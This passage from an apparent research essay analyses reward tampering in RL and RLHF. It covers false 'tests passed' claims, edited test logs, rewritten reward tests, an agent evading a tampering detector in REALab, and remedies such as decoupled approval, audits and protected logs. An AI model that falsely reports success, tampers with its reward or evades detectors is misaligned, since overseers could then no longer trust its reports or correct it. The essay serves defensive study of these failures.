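An ensemble, an edited reward model and an Auditor all rely on the text, so none of them can distinguish a true claim that "tests pass" from a false one when the rest of the input is the same.

The KL penalty can discourage false claims, but a moderate one has very little effect. Suppose the reference model claims a pass after 10% of failed fixes, and the reward model gives 1 to a claimed pass and 0 to an admitted failure. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring reply by e^(1/β). With β = 0.1, it claims a pass after 99.96% of failures. Even with β = 1, the rate rises from 10% to about 23%.

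The remedy is to have the training code run the tests and add the result to the input. In the earlier example, fixes worked 60% of the time and the policy always claimed a pass, which left an average squared error of 0.24 that could not be reduced using the reply alone. A test log that is right 95% of the time would lower this to about 0.05. If the policy can rewrite the log so that it always shows a pass, the error goes back to 0.24, so controlling write access to the log matters more than adding detail to it.

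REALab, the simulator in which an agent can push the blocks that store its reward, has a component for this kind of evidence, which Kumar and colleagues call a meter. The meter measures the true state of the simulation, such as how many apples the agent has collected, and passes the measurement to the supervisor but not to the agent. However, its reading is also stored in movable objects, so an agent can falsify the evidence as well as the reward. A test runner inside a coding agent's workspace has the same weakness.

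Independent evidence can also be expensive. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a trading firm and alters the program that values its assets. The program might then report $1 million in assets that would sell for $10. Selling everything would expose the error, but doing so regularly would cost too much.

Developers can check a random sample of claims instead of every claim. Suppose an honest report of failure gets a reward of 0, a false claim gets 1 if nobody checks it, and a false claim that a check exposes gets −c. If developers check a fraction q of claims, the average reward for lying is (1 − q) − q · c, which is negative when q is greater than 1 / (1 + c). With a penalty of 4, checking more than 20% of claims is enough to make lying worse than reporting failure, provided the checks are reliable and the policy cannot predict them.

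For an agent that acts over many steps, the evidence can include a full record of its commands, which puts a history-based reward into practice. If the agent edits a log, a judge who sees only the final version may find nothing wrong with it, but one who also sees the editing command can discount the log. The software that runs the commands should write this record, because an agent that keeps its own record can leave the edit out.

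### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a training method for cases where developers cannot put the feedback channel out of the agent's reach. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, a, and asks the supervisor to rate the other, k. Only the rating of k updates the policy. The supervisor's approval, δ(s, k), is meant to reflect the long-term consequences of taking k in state s, so the agent maximises it one step at a time.

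The method assumes that tampering adds the same amount, c(s′), to the rating of every possible query. This amount can depend on the new state s′, and so on the action a, but not on k. The expected update is then

E[ (δ(s, k) + c(s′)) · ∇ log π(k|s) ] = E[ δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k|s) ] + E[ c(s′) ] · E[ ∇ log π(k|s) ]

The last term factors into two averages because the agent draws a and k independently. The second average is zero for the same reason as in the KL calculation, so tampering does not affect the expected update.

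For example, suppose honest work deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the returned rating. An ordinary agent receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering. If a decoupled agent tampers 30% of the time, tampering adds an average of 3 to the rating for every query. Queries about work then average 4 and queries about tampering average 3, so work is still rated 1 higher.

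Like current-reward-function optimisation, the method tries to evaluate a plan by a standard that the plan has not yet had a chance to corrupt. A supervisor could do this more simply by rating every proposed action before the agent carries it out, but the agent would have to wait for each rating.

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in REALab. Their agents collected small apples worth 1 point each and could unlock a door to a large apple worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the reward the agent observed ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

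| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard reinforcement learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval without decoupling | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards it could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the improvement came from approval feedback alone. An agent that maximises approval one step at a time has no reason to travel to the blocks, but it will move them if it happens to pass nearby. Decoupling closed most of the remaining gap with the agent trained on true rewards. The two approval agents in the table used policy gradients. Versions that used Q-learning, as the standard agent did, tampered in 26% of episodes without decoupling and 12% with it. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, which is a far better source of feedback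 than most developers will have, and each result is an average over only two training runs.

The detector caught every episode of tampering by a standard agent that it had not been trained on. Once its output became part of the reward, a new agent learned to nudge each block a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes. A language model could similarly learn to evade any frozen detector in its reward function, including Beigi and colleagues' Auditor.

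In a language-model pipeline, decoupled approval suits an agent that can corrupt a shared channel. A coding agent could sample two commands, run one and have a judge rate the other. If the command it ran makes the judge raise every score, the agent gets no credit for the increase. Group normalisation in GRPO has a similar effect, because adding 10 to every score in a group also adds 10 to the mean, which is then subtracted from each score.

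The method does not stop a policy from making false claims in the text under review. If the judge rates a reply that falsely claims success, the claim raises only that reply's score, which breaks the assumption that corruption does not depend on the query. A conversation that persuades a rater to value flattery also breaks this assumption, because it raises the ratings of flattering replies more than those of other replies.

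### Rewarding what the policy believes

Belief-based rewards, which depend on what a model believes rather than what it reports, seem a natural remedy for false reports. A coding assistant that has just read the test output may represent the result internally even when its reply misstates it. Developers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads a fact from a model's activations, and use the probe's output in the reward.

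If training rewards the policy for believing that the tests passed, it rewards self-deception. The agents in Everitt and colleagues' proposal avoid this by using their present beliefs to evaluate future outcomes, but RLHF scores a reply after the policy has written it. A safer reward would depend on whether the reply agrees with the belief that the probe finds, and would use separate evidence to judge whether the fix works.

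The probe then becomes part of the implemented reward function, and it reads activations that change with every update to the policy. Even if the probe's weights stay fixed, a pattern that once meant "the tests failed" may come to mean something else. This is a version of the problem with a judge that shares weights with the policy. Beigi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both use internal activations, but neither group tests belief-based rewards. Their activations come from the reward model, so they show how the reward model represented a reply rather than what the policy believed when it wrote the reply.

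### Protecting the function and its training data

Preventing function tampering within a round is mostly a computer security problem. Developers can freeze the weights, the judge's prompt and the normalisation code, and run the scoring on a machine that the policy's tools cannot reach. Rescoring a few fixed responses after the round can reveal whether any part of the function has changed.

Retraining is harder to secure because it can create a route for tampering while correcting the reward model's misjudgements. New labels for the policy's current outputs correct those misjudgements, but they also let the outputs influence the function that scores the next round. Kumar and colleagues note that learning only from data collected beforehand can remove most opportunities to tamper, but they expect real systems to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, which lets the policy's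 outputs influence the reward function again.

Developers can reduce this influence and still repair the reward model, for example by having a separate model search for its errors. In Beigi and colleagues' comparison, retraining the reward model on responses from such a model, the Hacker, reduced code gaming from 56.9% to 32.3%. The policy under training did not write those responses, so its tendencies could not shape the new data. However, the Hacker may miss errors that the policy later finds.

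If developers do use the policy's outputs, they can break the correlations that make feedback tampering possible. In the "AI" keyword example, the better answer always contained the word, so the data fixed only the sum of the points for quality (q) and the keyword (k), q + k = 2. Suppose developers add pairs in which the better answer lacks the word and the worse one has it. If raters prefer the better answer by the same margin as before, then q − k = 2, and the two equations give q = 2 and k = 0. This method works only if someone already suspects the keyword. Diluting the policy's data with other data is less reliable, because Hahm and colleagues found that a small share of tampered pairs was enough to amplify the keyword.

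Whoever writes the responses, the labels also have to come from people or programs that can see the test results.

### Does the distinction earn its keep?

Africa and Ting argue that the remedies for wireheading and for the reward hacking seen so far "differ fundamentally". They define wireheading as manipulating the measurement of reward, and say that preventing it requires a system in which agents do not control their reward signals. For other reward hacking, they call for a better specification of what the designers want. Their self-grading experiment supports part of this, since disconnecting the grade from the reward reduced grade inflation without ending it. They also warn that disconnection may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, because it could inflate its grades to influence whether developers deploy it or which data they use next.

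A sceptic can reply that wireheading has no clear boundary, as Armstrong's growing domes illustrate. If wireheading and other specification gaming lie on a continuum, it would be surprising if a remedy solved all wireheading but no other specification gaming. The sceptic can still accept that remedies exist for kinds of wireheading with clear distinguishing features, but doubt that these kinds are the main source of danger.

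The evidence favours choosing a remedy for each kind of failure over a single remedy for wireheading as a whole. Decoupled approval works against corruption that affects every query equally, but fails against some other problems that people call wireheading. The perfect-reader test separates errors that better reading could fix from those it could not. Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent receives the same feedback whether it tampers with the reward function or corrupts the function's output at every step. The distinction does not affect what the agent learns in that case, but an engineer still has to know which part to repair.

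A deeper objection is that these remedies don't fix the real problem, which is that the agent tries to maximise a grader's output. Any realistic grader overrates some plans. An agent that wants the highest grade will look for those plans, and the more plans it can consider, the more likely it is that its top choice got its grade through an error. Improving the grader removes some errors but leaves the agent searching for the rest. On this view, developers should try to build an agent that cares about whether its code works rather than what grade it receives.

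An agent may be able to avoid fooling its own evaluator if it evaluates its search as well as its finished plans. An evaluator that detected the thought "find something that will fool my evaluator" could give it a low value before the agent worked out how to do it. This helps less in RLHF, where the reward model usually receives a finished response and not the process that led to it. It also doesn't stop a policy from repeating an exploit that it found by chance and was rewarded for.

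The objection concerns agents whose own goal is a high grade, and training with a grader need not produce such an agent. Ordinary RLHF also searches much less thoroughly than an ideal planner. Lyu and colleagues' original policy almost never wrote empty answers, so it did not exploit the fact that its judge would have accepted them. Closing particular routes to undeserved reward is therefore worthwhile, though a more capable policy may find others.

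### What developers can claim

How much developers should expect a better reward model to help depends on the kind of failure. More parameters and more comparisons should reduce misjudgements, as they did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. But those experiments contained no hidden facts, so they are not evidence that scale will help with false reports.

Developers can use this difference to diagnose a failure by rescoring a sample of suspicious outputs with a much stronger reward model that receives the same input. If the undeserved scores disappear, the original model misinterpreted the text. If they disappear only when someone runs the tests, the input lacked a necessary fact. The stronger model must not run the tests, because that would change the input as well as the model.

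As a safety claim, "the reward model was frozen" means only that no output changed the reward model's weights during that round. Other parts of the scoring may have changed, the inputs may have become misleading, and the outputs may later be used to train the next reward model. Freezing also preserves the reward model's initial errors, so the policy has the whole round to find them, as Zhao and colleagues' policy did.

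The table applies the classification to five cases. The last column lists a result for each that should make developers doubt the remedy, even if the training reward looks good.

| Case | Class | Deciding fact | Remedy | Evidence that the remedy failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish outscores a good answer | Adversarial-input failure | A competent reader can see that the text is worthless | Adversarial training or an Auditor | A new search finds other worthless text with high scores |
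| An assistant claims that tests passed after a failed fix | Reward-input tampering | The claim used to track the result and no longer does | Have the training code run the tests and give the result to the reward model | False claims still earn more than admitted failures |
| An agent edits a test log before the judge reads it | Reward-input tampering | The judge is unchanged, but its log no longer matches the test results | Store the log outside the agent's reach, or use decoupled approval if that is impossible | The judge's log disagrees with a protected rerun |
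| An agent rewrites the tests that compute its reward | Reward function tampering | The same program scores differently after the edit | Score programs with a protected copy of the tests | Fixed programs receive different scores before and after the round |
| A policy's habits distort the data for the next reward model | Feedback tampering, a form of reward function tampering | The policy's own outputs make a habit look like quality in the data | Add pairs in which the habit and quality vary separately | Responses that differ only in the habit still receive different scores |
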